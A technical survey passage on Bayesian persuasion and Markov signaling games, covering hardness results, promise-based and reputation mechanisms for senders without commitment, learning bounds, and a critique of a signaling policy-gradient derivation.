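A far-sighted receiver's willingness to obey in one state depends on the advice it expects in others. Gan and colleagues give a small example. A receiver can stay away or take part in a guessing task, where it earns 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. The sender knows the right answer and wants the receiver to take part once and then move on to a goal. If the sender always reveals the right answer, a myopic receiver does this and the sender earns 6. A far-sighted receiver keeps returning to the task because the advice there is so good, and the sender earns only 4/3. The sender does better if it gives the right answer 10 percent of the time and a random one otherwise, because the receiver still takes part but has less reason to return.

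Finding the right amount of advice in every state at once is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that researchers believe have no efficient solution. The proof turns any graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) into a persuasion problem. Each point gets an entrance, an office and an exit. At the entrance, the receiver can leave for a small reward or go into the office, where it faces a guessing task that is worth 1 with the sender's full advice and 0 without any. At the exit, the receiver can leave or go into the office of any joined point. The sender gets a reward only when the receiver leaves from an exit.

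If an office offers no advice, the receiver leaves at the entrance and the sender gets nothing. If two joined offices both offer full advice, the receiver goes from one to the other and never leaves, so the sender gets nothing. The sender therefore wants as many advising offices as possible, with no two of them joined. This is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate. Let λ be the number of states in which the sender has private information, and suppose a polynomial-time method guarantees the sender some share of the best possible gain from signaling. Unless P = NP, that share must shrink at least roughly as fast as 1/λ as λ grows. The result holds even when ω has only two possible values.

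Gan and colleagues also get around the problem by having the sender threaten to stop giving advice for good if the receiver ever disobeys. They compute the policy for a receiver that cares about later rewards but expects no later advice. For such a receiver, the value of the future is a fixed number for each state, so computing the policy is as easy as it is for a myopic receiver. They prove that the threat makes a truly far-sighted receiver obey the same recommendations. In the guessing example, the sender can give full advice and still get the receiver to move on. However, the threat does not always give the sender its best possible payoff.

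### Promises restore tractability

The hardness result applies to schemes that depend only on the current state and ω. In *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) argue that this is the wrong class to search. The sender here gains by remembering the past, unlike an agent in most Markov decision processes.

The example can naturally be read as a ride-hailing platform that wants drivers at an airport far from the city. Some drivers arrive with a paying passenger and others arrive empty. A platform that remembers how each driver arrived can persuade drivers to come empty by offering them a lucrative trip back, while giving the others a low-paying one. A platform without memory has to treat all drivers at the airport alike and cannot profitably attract the empty ones. In the numerical version, the sender earns 30 with memory and at most 25 without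 it.

Remembering everything is impractical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Bernasconi and colleagues replace the history with a single number, the promise ι, which is the least total reward that the receiver can expect from now on if it obeys. The recommendation depends on s, ω and ι. After each step, a rule g sets the next promise from the present state, recommendation and promise and the state that comes next. Two conditions keep the scheme sound:

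- **Honesty.** The receiver's expected reward at this step plus the expected next promise must be at least ι.
- **Obedience.** For each recommendation, the reward from obeying plus the next promise must be at least as much as the receiver could get by disobeying now and then continuing without advice.

Both conditions refer to only one step. The receiver does not need to work out all the later recommendations, because an honest promise summarizes their value.

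Suppose a letter game has two students in a row and one far-sighted recruiter. The professor values hiring the first student at 2 and the second at 1, and the recruiter's rewards are as before. Applying the one-shot scheme twice earns the professor 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. The professor can do better by recommending the first student regardless of quality and promising the recruiter an expected reward of 1/3 from the second. Hiring the first student gives the recruiter -1/3 on average. An honest letter about the second gives 1/3, which keeps the promise and makes up the loss. A recruiter who refuses the first student gets no second letter and ends up with 0, so obeying is just as good. The professor earns 2 + 1/3 by being honest about the student whose hiring the professor values less.

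Bernasconi and colleagues prove that some promise-based scheme always does as well as the best scheme with full memory. To compute a scheme, they restrict promises to a fine grid of values and work backward from the last step, recording the sender's best payoff for each state and promise. The resulting scheme gives the sender at least the optimal payoff, and the receiver could gain at most ε by disobeying it. The computation takes time polynomial in the problem's size and in 1/ε.

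Gan and colleagues show that the problem stays hard to approximate for schemes that recall any fixed number of past steps, since one can add idle steps to the game until the sender has forgotten whatever mattered. A scheme that tracks promises avoids this problem because it can carry a promise through any number of idle steps. Unlike Gan and colleagues, Bernasconi and colleagues assume a finite number of steps. This does not explain why the results differ, since Bernasconi and colleagues also prove that memoryless schemes are hard to optimize even in problems with three steps.

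### Senders that have to learn the environment

So far the sender has known all the probabilities and rewards. A sender that does not know them must experiment, and theorists measure the resulting losses over T repetitions of the game, called episodes. Regret is the total reward the sender would have earned with the best persuasive policy minus what it did earn. Violation is the total reward that receivers lose by following recommendations instead of choosing their own best action.

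Low regret alone is a poor goal. If the professor recommends 60 percent of weak students and the recruiter obeys, the professor earns 0.73 per student, more than the best persuasive payoff of 0.67. Regret is then negative, but violation grows by 0.07 per student.

Wu and colleagues study a sender that knows the receivers' rewards but not the prior, its own rewards or the transition probabilities. Their algorithm is optimistic about the sender's rewards, adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. It is pessimistic about the prior, choosing a scheme that receivers would obey under every prior that fits the data. For example, if the professor knows only that 30 to 37 percent of students are strong, the safe choice is to recommend at most three in seven weak students instead of one in two. This safety margin shrinks as data accumulate.

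With high probability, this algorithm's recommendations are persuasive in every episode and its regret grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so average regret per episode roughly halves when T quadruples. The proof assumes that in every state, each action has probability at least p₀ of being the receiver's best by a margin of at least D. In the letter game, p₀ is 1/3 and D is 1. The regret bound is proportional to 1/(p₀D), so it is weak when some action is rarely the best or is best only by a small margin.

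This safety depends on myopic receivers with known rewards. Recommending such a receiver's best action for the actual ω is persuasive whatever the prior, so the sender always has a safe option. A far-sighted receiver's best action also depends on later chance events. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022) find in *Sequential Information Design: Learning to Persuade in the Dark* that a sender who does not know the prior cannot commit to persuasive schemes for a far-sighted receiver.

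In *Markov Persuasion Processes*, Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024) object that a real platform rarely knows its users' rewards. A streaming service, for instance, does not know exactly which films each viewer would enjoy. The sender in their model starts with no knowledge of the environment. If it learns after each episode what reward every possible action would have given both parties in the situations that came up, regret and violation both grow like √T.

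If the algorithm is given only the rewards of the actions that receivers took, it has no direct data on what they would have gained by disobeying. It then needs an initial exploration phase, whose length depends on a number α between 1/2 and 1. Regret grows like T^α and violation like T^(1−α/2).

| α | Regret when T grows 100-fold | Violation when T grows 100-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 10 times as large | 32 times as large |
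| 2/3 | 22 times as large | 22 times as large |
| 1 | 100 times as large | 10 times as large |

Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on both rates at once. They compare two environments in which the sender wants the same action, which is good for the receiver in one and bad in the other. Until the sender can tell which environment it is in, recommending the action risks violation and avoiding it risks regret.

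Their analysis also assumes that receivers follow every recommendation while the sender is still learning. They justify this on the grounds that the average violation goes to zero, so obeying is eventually in the receivers' interest. But early receivers can lose by obeying, and a receiver that learned from its own rewards might stop following the recommendations before they improved.

### Receivers whose beliefs depend on earlier play

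In both Markov persuasion processes, the prior over ω does not depend on the agents' past actions. *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023) drops this assumption and lets the receivers' actions change the hidden state, as they can in a Markov signaling game. Each receiver is still myopic and appears only once, and the sender maximizes its average reward over an infinite run.

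What a receiver believes before any signal arrives now depends on how much it knows about the past. If it knows nothing, its prior is the long-run frequency of each state, which depends on the sender's scheme, much as the occupancy measure does in a Markov signaling game. Iyer and colleagues nevertheless obtain a linear program by changing the unknowns. They let z(s, a) be the long-run share of steps in which the state is s and the receiver takes action a. The sender's problem becomes

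maximize Σₛ Σₐ z(s, a) · rⁱ(s, a)

subject to Σₛ z(s, a) · [rʲ(s, a) − rʲ(s, a′)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions a and a′,

Σₛ Σₐ z(s, a) · p(s′ | s, a) = Σₐ z(s′, a) for every state s′,

with shares that are not negative and sum to 1. The equation in the last line requires the game to enter each state as often as it is in it. Everything is linear in z, and the sender recovers its scheme from φ(a | s) = z(s, a) / Σₓ z(s, x).

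The same substitution would make Lin and colleagues' constraints linear if their receiver were myopic and had no observation of its own. It fails for a far-sighted receiver because the long-run values Wʲ in the brackets also depend on the scheme.

A receiver who knows the history is harder to persuade. In Iyer and colleagues' example, there are two states and two actions, each labeled 0 and 1. The receiver wants to match the action to the state, while the sender always wants action 1. The state stays the same with probability 0.8 after action 0 and switches with probability 0.8 after action 1. If every receiver chooses action 1, the two states are equally common in the long run. A receiver who knows nothing about the history is then indifferent between the actions and can follow a constant recommendation of action 1, which gives the sender its preferred action every time.

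A receiver who knows the previous state and action starts instead with a belief of either 0.8 or 0.2 that the state is 1. At 0.8, the sender can still get action 1 every time. At 0.2, the sender can get it only 40 percent of the time, for the same reason that the professor is limited to twice the share of strong students. Under the best scheme, the receiver starts with the 0.8 belief one time in five, so the sender's average payoff is 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.52.

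Between these extremes, the sender's best payoff rises as the receivers' information gets older. The best scheme appears much harder to compute in these cases, but Iyer and colleagues construct a simple scheme that does not depend on history and is nearly optimal when the information is old enough.

### A state that the receiver cannot influence

Another line of work, Markovian persuasion, studies a hidden state that evolves regardless of what the receiver does. The receiver acts on its current belief but remembers past signals, so today's signal also affects its belief about tomorrow's state. A patient sender must therefore weigh the immediate benefit of a revealing signal against the loss of private information it could use later.

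Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, proves that patience never helps the sender if the state starts from a stationary distribution, which stays the same over time. The sender's payoff is a weighted average over steps, so that senders with different discount factors can be compared. In the proof, the receiver's memory is erased with some probability at each step. After each erasure, the receiver's belief returns to the stationary distribution and the game restarts. The time between erasures has the same probability distribution as the horizon of a sender with a certain discount factor, and more frequent erasures correspond to less patience. An adversary who could add erasures could therefore turn a patient sender's situation into that of a less patient sender, which lets Shaiderman compare the two values.

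The starting belief affects the sender's value. In earlier work with Ehud Lehrer, Shaiderman found that if every state can be reached from every other and the receiver knows the starting state, the sender's average value never falls as patience grows, where the average weights each starting state by its long-run frequency. If the chain also does not cycle with a fixed period, the value converges to the same number from any starting belief as the discount factor δ approaches 1, with an error of order (1 − δ) · log(1/(1 − δ)).

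### Which assumptions fail in a Markov signaling game

All of these theorems assume that the sender commits to a signaling scheme and that the receiver knows the scheme, and neither is true in a Markov signaling game. Each positive result also relies on at least one further assumption that these games do not generally satisfy.

| Result | Further assumption that can fail |
| --- | --- |
| Gan and colleagues: efficient solution for myopic receivers | The private information is new at each step and does not affect the next state |
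| Bernasconi and colleagues: efficient promise-based schemes | The sender remembers past play and stops advising after disobedience |
| Wu and colleagues: regret of order √T | Each receiver is new, myopic and aware of the prior, and the sender knows its rewards |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues: rates for regret and violation | Myopic receivers obey while the sender is still learning |
| Iyer and colleagues: linear programs with a moving hidden state | Receivers are myopic and know the transition probabilities |
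| Shaiderman: patience does not help | The receiver cannot influence the state, and it remembers past signals |

The hardness result, however, does carry over to Markov signaling games, because combining s and ω into one state and letting the receiver observe only s turns any problem of Gan and colleagues into such a game. Even if the sender could commit, finding even a nearly optimal memoryless scheme for a far-sighted receiver would still be NP-hard in the worst case. This does not rule out good results in particular small games, or with receivers that discount the future as steeply as those in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

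As in one-shot persuasion, no equilibrium of a Markov signaling game can give the sender more than it would get by committing to the best memoryless scheme, provided that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. This limit does not apply during training, when a receiver may temporarily follow signals that make it worse off.

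## Theorems for senders who cannot commit

In the one-shot letter game without commitment, nobody gets hired in any equilibrium.

To prove this, let h(σ) be the probability that the recruiter hires after letter σ. The professor earns h(σ) on average by sending σ, whether the student is strong or weak, so it sends only letters that maximize h(σ). Call this maximum h\*. If h\* were above 0, every letter the professor sends would lead to hiring with some probability. A rational recruiter hires only if it believes the student is strong with probability at least 1/2, so its posterior belief would have to be at least 1/2 after every letter sent. But the recruiter's posterior beliefs must average out to the prior of 1/3, so h\* is 0.

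A professor with a weak student would copy whichever letter gets the most hires, until that letter no longer justified hiring. The proof holds for any number of letters and any amount of randomizing. Letters may still carry a little information in equilibrium, for instance by raising the probability that a student is strong from 1/3 to 0.4, but never enough to change the recruiter's decision.

The outcome worth nearly 2/3 to the professor is therefore not an equilibrium of this game. Lin and colleagues call it one, but that is true only if the professor must choose and announce its scheme before seeing the student.

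Repeating the game does not help if neither agent has a memory, and the proof then works for every discount factor.

### Can interaction during training replace the promise?

Lin and colleagues justify dropping the commitment assumption by appealing to reputation. A sender that meets many receivers in turn needs them to believe it, so it has a reason to keep to a credible scheme. This works only if receivers can pass on what they have learned, they add, because otherwise the sender could claim to use a respectable scheme while using an exploitative one. In their view, the repeated interactions of training make this reputation effect possible.

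Those interactions can teach the receiver what the scheme is, but they don't give the sender a reason to keep to it. Suppose the recruiter has learned to hire every recommended student. Each extra recommendation for a weak student then gives the professor another point, so a professor that learns only from its own reward will keep raising q, even past one half, until the recruiter learns to ignore the letters. The professor then gets no reward whichever letter it sends, so it has no gradient to lead it back to a lower q.

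The sender in Lin and colleagues' main method avoids this because its training penalizes violations of the obedience constraints, with a weight the designers fix beforehand. The penalty pushes q back below one half even while the recruiter is still hiring everyone recommended. When Lin and colleagues removed the penalty, the recruiter in the letter game ended up hiring no one.

The constraint can fairly be described as a substitute for foresight, since a professor who understood that the recruiter would eventually stop hiring would keep q below one half out of self-interest. The professor in this example never learns this from its own rewards. Interaction can therefore replace the announcement of a scheme, but the sender keeps to the scheme largely because of the constraint.

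### What a public record can achieve

Lin and colleagues also suggest that receivers could rate senders and refuse to deal with those who have bad ratings. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) works out how far such records can replace commitment. Its example is an online seller who charges 2 for every item. One item in three is worth 3 to the buyer, and the rest are worth 1. Each buyer is new, and buyers leave public reviews. The payoffs are the same as in the letter game, so the seller can be treated as a professor who faces a new recruiter for each student.

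Suppose first that reviews are always accurate and that everyone can see every past letter and review. After a bad hire, the professor and the recruiters switch to babbling for long enough that the professor loses one hire's worth of future reward. Lying then gains the professor 1 and loses 1 in future reward, so honesty is an equilibrium. The recruiters lose nothing by punishing, since letters carry no information during babbling and refusing to hire is their best response.

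This works only if the professor is patient, because even the harshest punishment, babbling forever, deters lying only if γ is at least 3/4. The threshold is the same as in the game that ends after a weak hire, because recruiters who never hire again are as bad for the professor as the end of the game.

Honesty earns the professor only 1/3 per student, though, and the public record cannot support anything better. To recommend some weak students and not others, the professor must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth about them. A lie brings 1 today and the truth brings 0, so the lie must cost exactly 1 later, and the professor gains nothing overall from lying. Best and Quigley prove that the sender's average payoff cannot exceed the highest value, over all possible schemes, of

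Σₛ μ₀(s) · min { v(σ) : the scheme sometimes sends σ in state s }

where v(σ) is the sender's immediate payoff from signal σ. With commitment, the average over the signals sent in each state would replace the minimum. The two generally agree only if the best scheme never randomizes. Best and Quigley conclude that a patient sender can typically match the commitment payoff only if the best scheme has this property and the feedback is perfect.

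Inaccurate reviews further lower the professor's best average payoff, because recruiters sometimes punish an honest professor when a strong student gets a bad review. If reviews are accurate with probability p, that payoff is (2p − 1)/(3p).

One of Best and Quigley's two remedies uses a coin under a cup. Before each letter, the professor tosses the coin, looks at it, and recommends a weak student only if it shows heads. The recruiter lifts the cup after deciding and records the coin along with the review. A weak hire goes unpunished if the coin showed heads, but proves that the professor broke the rule if it showed tails. The lies still look random to the recruiter when it decides, but anyone can check afterwards whether the rule allowed them. Two programs could do the same with a random number that stays hidden from the receiver until it has acted.

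The other remedy is to show recruiters less. A review site rates the professor "good" or "bad" and hides the individual reviews. A good rating lasts for a long block of students, after which the site counts the bad reviews. If there are too many, the rating is bad for a fixed period, and recruiters ignore the professor's letters. Near the end of a block, a professor who is well below the limit on bad reviews will recommend everybody. A recruiter who knew the professor was in this position would ignore the letter, but one who sees only the rating can't tell how far along the block is, and so treats each letter as being as reliable as the average one.

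| What recruiters can see | Patient professor's best average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the past | 0 |
| All letters and reviews, 75 percent accurate | 0.22 |
| All letters and reviews, 90 percent accurate | 0.30 |
| All letters and reviews, always accurate | 0.33 |
| The same, plus the coin | 0.67 |
| Only a good or bad rating | nearly 0.67 |

The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, extends the result on ratings by showing that coarse summary statistics can support, without loss, any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk.

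Some evidence comes from finance, where a 2002 rule made American brokerages disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations then fell from 60 to 42 percent, and prices began to react more strongly to them. Best and Quigley find this broadly in line with their model, though we cannot tell from a single rule change whether the summary statistics were what restored trust.

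### What receivers must see and remember

All of these punishments require someone to compare letters with outcomes. Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, study the case where receivers see the sender's past messages but not the facts behind them. In their reputation model, receivers think the sender may be a type that always follows a particular rule, and an opportunistic sender can gain by imitating that type. A sender can then become known for how often it sends each message, but not necessarily for sending it in the right cases. It can still secure its commitment payoff if receivers can tell the possible types apart statistically and if, roughly, no other strategy with the same message frequencies would suit the sender as well.

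The letter game does not meet that last requirement. A professor who recommends two thirds of students at random leaves the same record of letters as one who uses the best scheme, and earns just as much from each hire. So the record gives recruiters no reason to believe the next letter.

The memory can be short in some games. In Pei (2024), *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, each short-run player sees only how often the patient player took each action in the last K periods. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, the patient player secures roughly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium even when K = 1. The receiver's policy in a Markov signaling game corresponds to K = 0. In other games play can end for good, as it does after a weak hire in the modified letter game. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that reputation then guarantees the commitment payoff only under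 two extra conditions.

#### Quotas on what the sender may report

Counting messages can be enough to deter lies if the sender cares, even slightly, about which cases get which message. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) studies a game whose state follows a Markov chain that the receiver's actions do not affect. Both agents are patient and remember the past. The receiver sees the messages and its own actions but never its payoffs, so it cannot catch a lie directly.

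Instead, it sets quotas that match the true frequencies, so in every block of 300 students the professor may call 100 strong and 200 weak. Once the professor uses up one quota, the recruiter ignores the professor's reports for the rest of the block and acts as if each remaining student had received the other label. The professor can therefore call a weak student strong only by also calling a strong student weak.

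Whether this swap pays depends on the professor's rewards. If every hire is worth 1, the professor gains nothing from the swap and loses nothing either, and the theorem needs a strict loss. Suppose that a strong hire is worth 1.1. A swap then costs the professor 0.1, so it reports truthfully almost all the time. More generally, with y(s) for the receiver's response to a report of state s, the condition is

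Σₛ rⁱ(s, y(s)) > Σₛ rⁱ(s, y(f(s))) for every way f of permuting the states, other than leaving them all in place.

The frequencies of the states do not appear, because a lie that respects the quotas must swap equal numbers.

Renault and colleagues prove that patient agents can then come close to any outcome that satisfies the weak version of this inequality and gives the receiver at least its babbling payoff. The proof also uses a public source of random numbers. In one such outcome of the letter game with the 1.1 reward, the professor writes honest letters and the recruiter hires only strong students, which gives the professor 0.37 and the recruiter 0.33. In another, the professor is just as honest, but the recruiter also hires half of the students the professor calls weak. The professor then gets 0.70, the same as it could get with commitment, and the recruiter gets 0.

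A recruiter would accept this because the professor can punish too. If the recruiter stops hiring the agreed share of weak students, the professor stops writing informative letters. In this case a long relationship does replace commitment, but both agents need to look ahead and remember what the other did.

Some chains allow finer checks than a count. In one of Renault and colleagues' examples, the state moves around a ring of five positions, one step at a time, and the sender would like to swap two neighboring positions in its reports. The swap leaves the frequencies unchanged but sometimes produces a jump the real state could never make. A receiver that starts babbling after an impossible jump can keep the sender honest if the gain from swapping is small enough. Such checks add nothing when there are only two states or when each state is an independent draw, as in the letter game.

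These theorems do not cover Markov signaling games in general, where the receiver's actions affect the state. For example, there are no fixed frequencies that a navigator's reports should match, because where the ship goes depends on how the helmsman responds to them.

#### Why a receiver may refuse good advice

Since honest letters and nearly worthless ones can both be part of an equilibrium, a far-sighted recruiter has a reason to hold out for the better kind. Suppose the professor uses q = 0.45. Following the letters earns the recruiter 1/30 per student, so refusing a recommended student looks like a mistake. But if the recruiter hires nobody for n students and the professor then turns honest for good, the recruiter earns 1/3 per student from that point on. Refusing pays if

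γⁿ · 1/3 > 1/30, which means γⁿ > 1/10

With γ = 0.9, a recruiter gains by refusing up to 21 students in a strike. With γ = 0.1, the value in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the recruiter only breaks even by refusing a single student, and a myopic recruiter never strikes.

The professor loses far more per student during a strike than the recruiter does, and would do better even with honest letters than with no hires. But the professor may also expect the recruiter to give in first, so the obedience constraints no longer determine what the recruiter should do. Lin and colleagues try to prevent strikes by requiring the sender to leave the receiver a minimum gain. The requirement makes good advice more attractive to follow, but the designers again impose it on the sender.

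### Evidence that the sender can hide but not forge

A sender may not need to commit if it can prove what it says. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* by Arieli and Stewart (2025), the sender does not know the state at first. It runs experiments in private and then chooses which results to show the receiver. The receiver can verify these results but does not know how many others the sender is hiding.

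Suppose that the professor tests students instead of judging them. It can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on, and only the professor knows the number. It picks a test that strong students always pass and weak students pass one time in three, runs it as often as possible and shows a single pass if there is one. A weak student fails every time with probability

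1/2 · 2/3 + 1/4 · (2/3)² + 1/8 · (2/3)³ + … = 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

So half of the weak students end up with a pass to show, as under the best scheme with commitment, and the professor earns 2/3. If the recruiter took one pass at face value, the chance that the student is strong would be 60 percent. The recruiter allows for hidden failures and lowers this to 50 percent. The professor compensates for the recruiter's suspicion by choosing a harder test.

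Arieli and Stewart prove that this kind of construction works quite generally, under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the receiver must have some response that the sender likes no better, in any state, than the responses it gets under the best scheme. The weak point of the result is its notion of equilibrium, which does not limit what the receiver believes after the sender does something unexpected. If the professor unexpectedly showed a test that proved the student strong, the recruiter could still conclude that the student was weak.

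In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) rule out such beliefs and get a less favorable answer. In their model, the sender commits to one public experiment and may then run more in private and hide the results. If the receiver knows how many more the sender can run, hiding is not a problem, because the sender runs that many uninformative experiments and shows them all, which proves that it has nothing else. Hiding becomes a problem when the receiver is unsure of the number.

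The letter game does not have this problem. If the student passes the best public test, the recruiter hires, and the professor would gain nothing from further proof that the student is strong. If the student fails, the student is certainly weak. The professor therefore never has a reason to reveal more, so some equilibrium gives the professor the full 2/3.

In a variant of this example, the recruiter offers a junior job, worth 2 to the professor, when the chance that a student is strong is between 1/3 and 2/3, and a senior job, worth 3, when it is higher. One student in four is strong. A professor who could commit would use a test that gives students who pass exactly a 1/3 chance of being strong, and three quarters of students would get junior jobs. But a professor who can run another test would use it on those who pass and show the result whenever it proves the student strong. Students who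 passed the first test but had no second result to show would then have less than a 1/3 chance of being strong, so the recruiter would offer them no job.

If the professor can run a second test half the time, the professor's best equilibrium payoff is 1.31 by Dai and colleagues' formula, compared with 1.50 under commitment and 0.75 under full honesty. The loss is modest here, but with other payoffs it can eliminate nearly all of commitment's advantage over honesty.

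Neither model fits a Markov signaling game as it stands, because the receiver there cannot verify anything.

### Receivers that estimate the scheme

Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, keep the sender's scheme fixed but drop the announcement. The receiver learns the true state after each round, counts how often each signal has gone with each state, and takes the best action according to those counts. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the sender's expected loss in round k, compared with a receiver that knows the scheme, is at most

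Σ_σ √(P(σ) / k) · ν(σ) / d(σ)

Here ν(σ) measures how uncertain the state remains after signal σ, and d(σ) is the distance from the posterior to the nearest belief at which the receiver would change its action.

The most profitable letters do badly on this measure because they leave the recruiter close to indifferent. The bound is about 15/√k for q = 0.45 and 2/√k for q = 0.25. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the professor would need about 23,000 rounds in the first case and 400 in the second.

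The bound is cautious, but a professor does earn more by lying less when the recruiter has only a small sample to learn from. Suppose the recruiter has seen how 20 recommended students turned out and hires if at least half were strong. With q = 0.45, the recruiter trusts the letters 68 percent of the time, and the professor earns 0.43 per student instead of the 0.63 they would earn if the letters were always trusted. With q = 0.25, the recruiter trusts the letters 96 percent of the time, and the professor earns 0.48.

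The recruiter also benefits, earning 0.16 per student at q = 0.25 but only 0.02 at q = 0.45. *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) shows that in many problems the receiver's best sample size is therefore finite. More data helps the receiver under any fixed scheme, but it also lets the sender use a less informative one. Suspicion can also give the sender a reason to be more informative. In Ko's *Persuasion in the Long Run*, receivers compare the sender's scheme with the possibility that the signals mean nothing, and may switch to that view if the record supports it. Full disclosure can then earn the sender more in the long run than the one-shot optimum.

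The bound also grows with the number of signals, since the receiver has to learn what each one means. Probine and colleagues' receiver counts each signal separately, but a neural network may treat similar signals alike, so this growth may not count against Lin and colleagues' preference for large signal sets.

These three models all assume a sender that keeps to its scheme. A sender that does not can easily exploit a recruiter that averages over its whole history, but only for a while. After 100 honest recommendations, the professor could get about 100 weak students hired in a row before the share of strong ones fell below half. In the long run, weak hires cannot outnumber strong ones by more than one, so a patient professor gets about 2/3 per student without committing to a scheme. The running average acts much like Best and Quigley's rating, because the recruiter responds to the professor's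 overall record rather than its current behavior. However, the professor has to plan around how the recruiter learns, and ordinary policy gradient training treats the recruiter's policy as fixed.

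## How the sender's learning rule is derived

Ordinary policy gradient learning adjusts the sender's parameters η to increase its reward against the receiver's current policy. Lin and colleagues add a term for the receiver's policy, which gives the signaling gradient, and penalize the sender for violating a version of the obedience constraints. The penalty is the more important change in the letter game. They justify the added term with a claim about the ordinary gradient that the paper's own definitions do not support.

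### The signaling gradient, step by step

The sender wants to raise Vⁱ(s₀), its expected return from the first state. Because the signal drops out of the value of an action, the Bellman equation for the sender reads

Vⁱ(s) = Σₒ q(o | s) Σ_σ Σₐ φ(σ | s, o) · π(a | o, σ) · Wⁱ(s, a)

The parameters η affect this value in two places. They shape the signal sent now, and they shape all later signals, which enter through Wⁱ. Differentiating with respect to η therefore gives

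∇Vⁱ(s) = f(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) · ∇Vⁱ(s′)

where f(s) = Σₒ q(o | s) Σ_σ Σₐ ∇[φ(σ | s, o) · π(a | o, σ)] · Wⁱ(s, a)

Here P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the current φ and π. The immediate reward does not appear in the last term because η cannot change the reward for a given state and action.

The equation expresses the gradient in one state through the gradients in the states that follow. Lin and colleagues substitute it into itself again and again, until only the f terms are left:

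∇Vⁱ(s₀) = Σₛ h(s) · f(s)

As before, h(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits discounted. The sender does not have to work out how η changes the frequencies of the states, which would be hard to learn from experience. The proof of the ordinary policy gradient uses the same technique. Dividing h by its sum gives the occupancy measure d, so the gradient is proportional to the average of f under d.

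The last step is the product rule, in the form ∇[φ · π] = φ · π · (∇log φ + ∇log π). The factor φ · π is the probability that the signal and the action actually occur, so the sum becomes an average over play:

∇Vⁱ(s₀) ∝ E[ Wⁱ(s, a) · (∇log φ(σ | s, o) + ∇log π(a | o, σ)) ]

This is Lin and colleagues' Lemma 4.1. All the gradients are with respect to the sender's η, including the gradient of the receiver's policy π. In their experiments, they subtract Vⁱ(s) from Wⁱ(s, a) to make the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

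### Whether the ordinary gradient is biased

A sender that treated its signals as ordinary actions would instead follow

E[ Qⁱ(s, σ) · ∇log φ(σ | s, o) ]

Lin and colleagues argue that this expression does not depend on the receiver's action and is therefore biased, meaning it would be wrong on average even with unlimited data. They repeat the claim in slides from March 2024. No published review or reply appears to address it, but the definitions in the paper are enough to check it.

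The sender's parameters η determine how likely each signal is, but they are not among the receiver's parameters θ. Once the letter "1" has arrived, the probability that the recruiter hires does not depend on η. So if the signals are discrete and the receiver is fixed, ∇log π is zero and the added term vanishes. The remaining term is the average of Wⁱ(s, a) · ∇log φ. For a given state and signal, averaging Wⁱ over the receiver's actions gives Qⁱ by definition, so the two gradients are equal. The receiver's action does not appear in the ordinary gradient because Qⁱ has already averaged over it.

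The letter game confirms this. Suppose the recruiter hires with probability 0.6 after letter 1 and 0.2 after letter 0. The professor sends letter 1 for every strong student and for a share y of the weak ones. The professor's expected payoff is

1/3 · 0.6 + 2/3 · [0.6y + 0.2(1 − y)]

and its slope in y is 2/3 · 0.4, or about 0.27. For the ordinary gradient, note that the derivative of log y is 1/y and the derivative of log(1 − y) is −1/(1 − y). The average is

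2/3 · [y · 0.6 · 1/y − (1 − y) · 0.2 · 1/(1 − y)] = 2/3 · (0.6 − 0.2)

which is the same slope, with no term for the receiver's policy.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule behind this result. When a parameter influences one random quantity, which in turn influences another, the probability of the second quantity given the first does not appear in the gradient estimate. A learner can therefore use the estimate without knowing that probability, just as the professor can improve its letters without knowing how the recruiter decides. An additional term is necessary only if the parameter also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the sampled signal.

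### Differentiable signals and double counting

In Lin and colleagues' experiments the added term is not simply zero, because they use a technique called Gumbel-Softmax to make signals differentiable. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace the random choice among discrete options with the blend

zₖ = exp((log φₖ + gₖ) / τ) / Σₘ exp((log φₘ + gₘ) / τ)

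where φₖ is the probability of option k, each gₖ is a random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and τ is a setting called the temperature. Choosing the option with the largest log φₖ + gₖ would reproduce the original probabilities exactly. The formula softens that choice, so a professor might send a mixture of 97 percent letter 1 and 3 percent letter 0. A small change in η then changes the mixture slightly, and backpropagation (the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks) can follow the change through the recruiter's network.

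Lowering the temperature brings the mixture closer to a single letter but makes the gradients noisier. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. They also describe a "straight-through" version, which sends a single letter but computes the gradient as if it had sent the mixture.

Once signals are differentiable, the sender can estimate the same gradient in two ways. The ∇log φ term holds the signals fixed and measures how η changes their probabilities. The ∇log π term holds the random numbers fixed and measures how η changes the signal itself, and thus the receiver's response. Schulman and colleagues present these as alternatives. For a truly continuous signal, each is exact on its own, so adding them gives twice the correct gradient.

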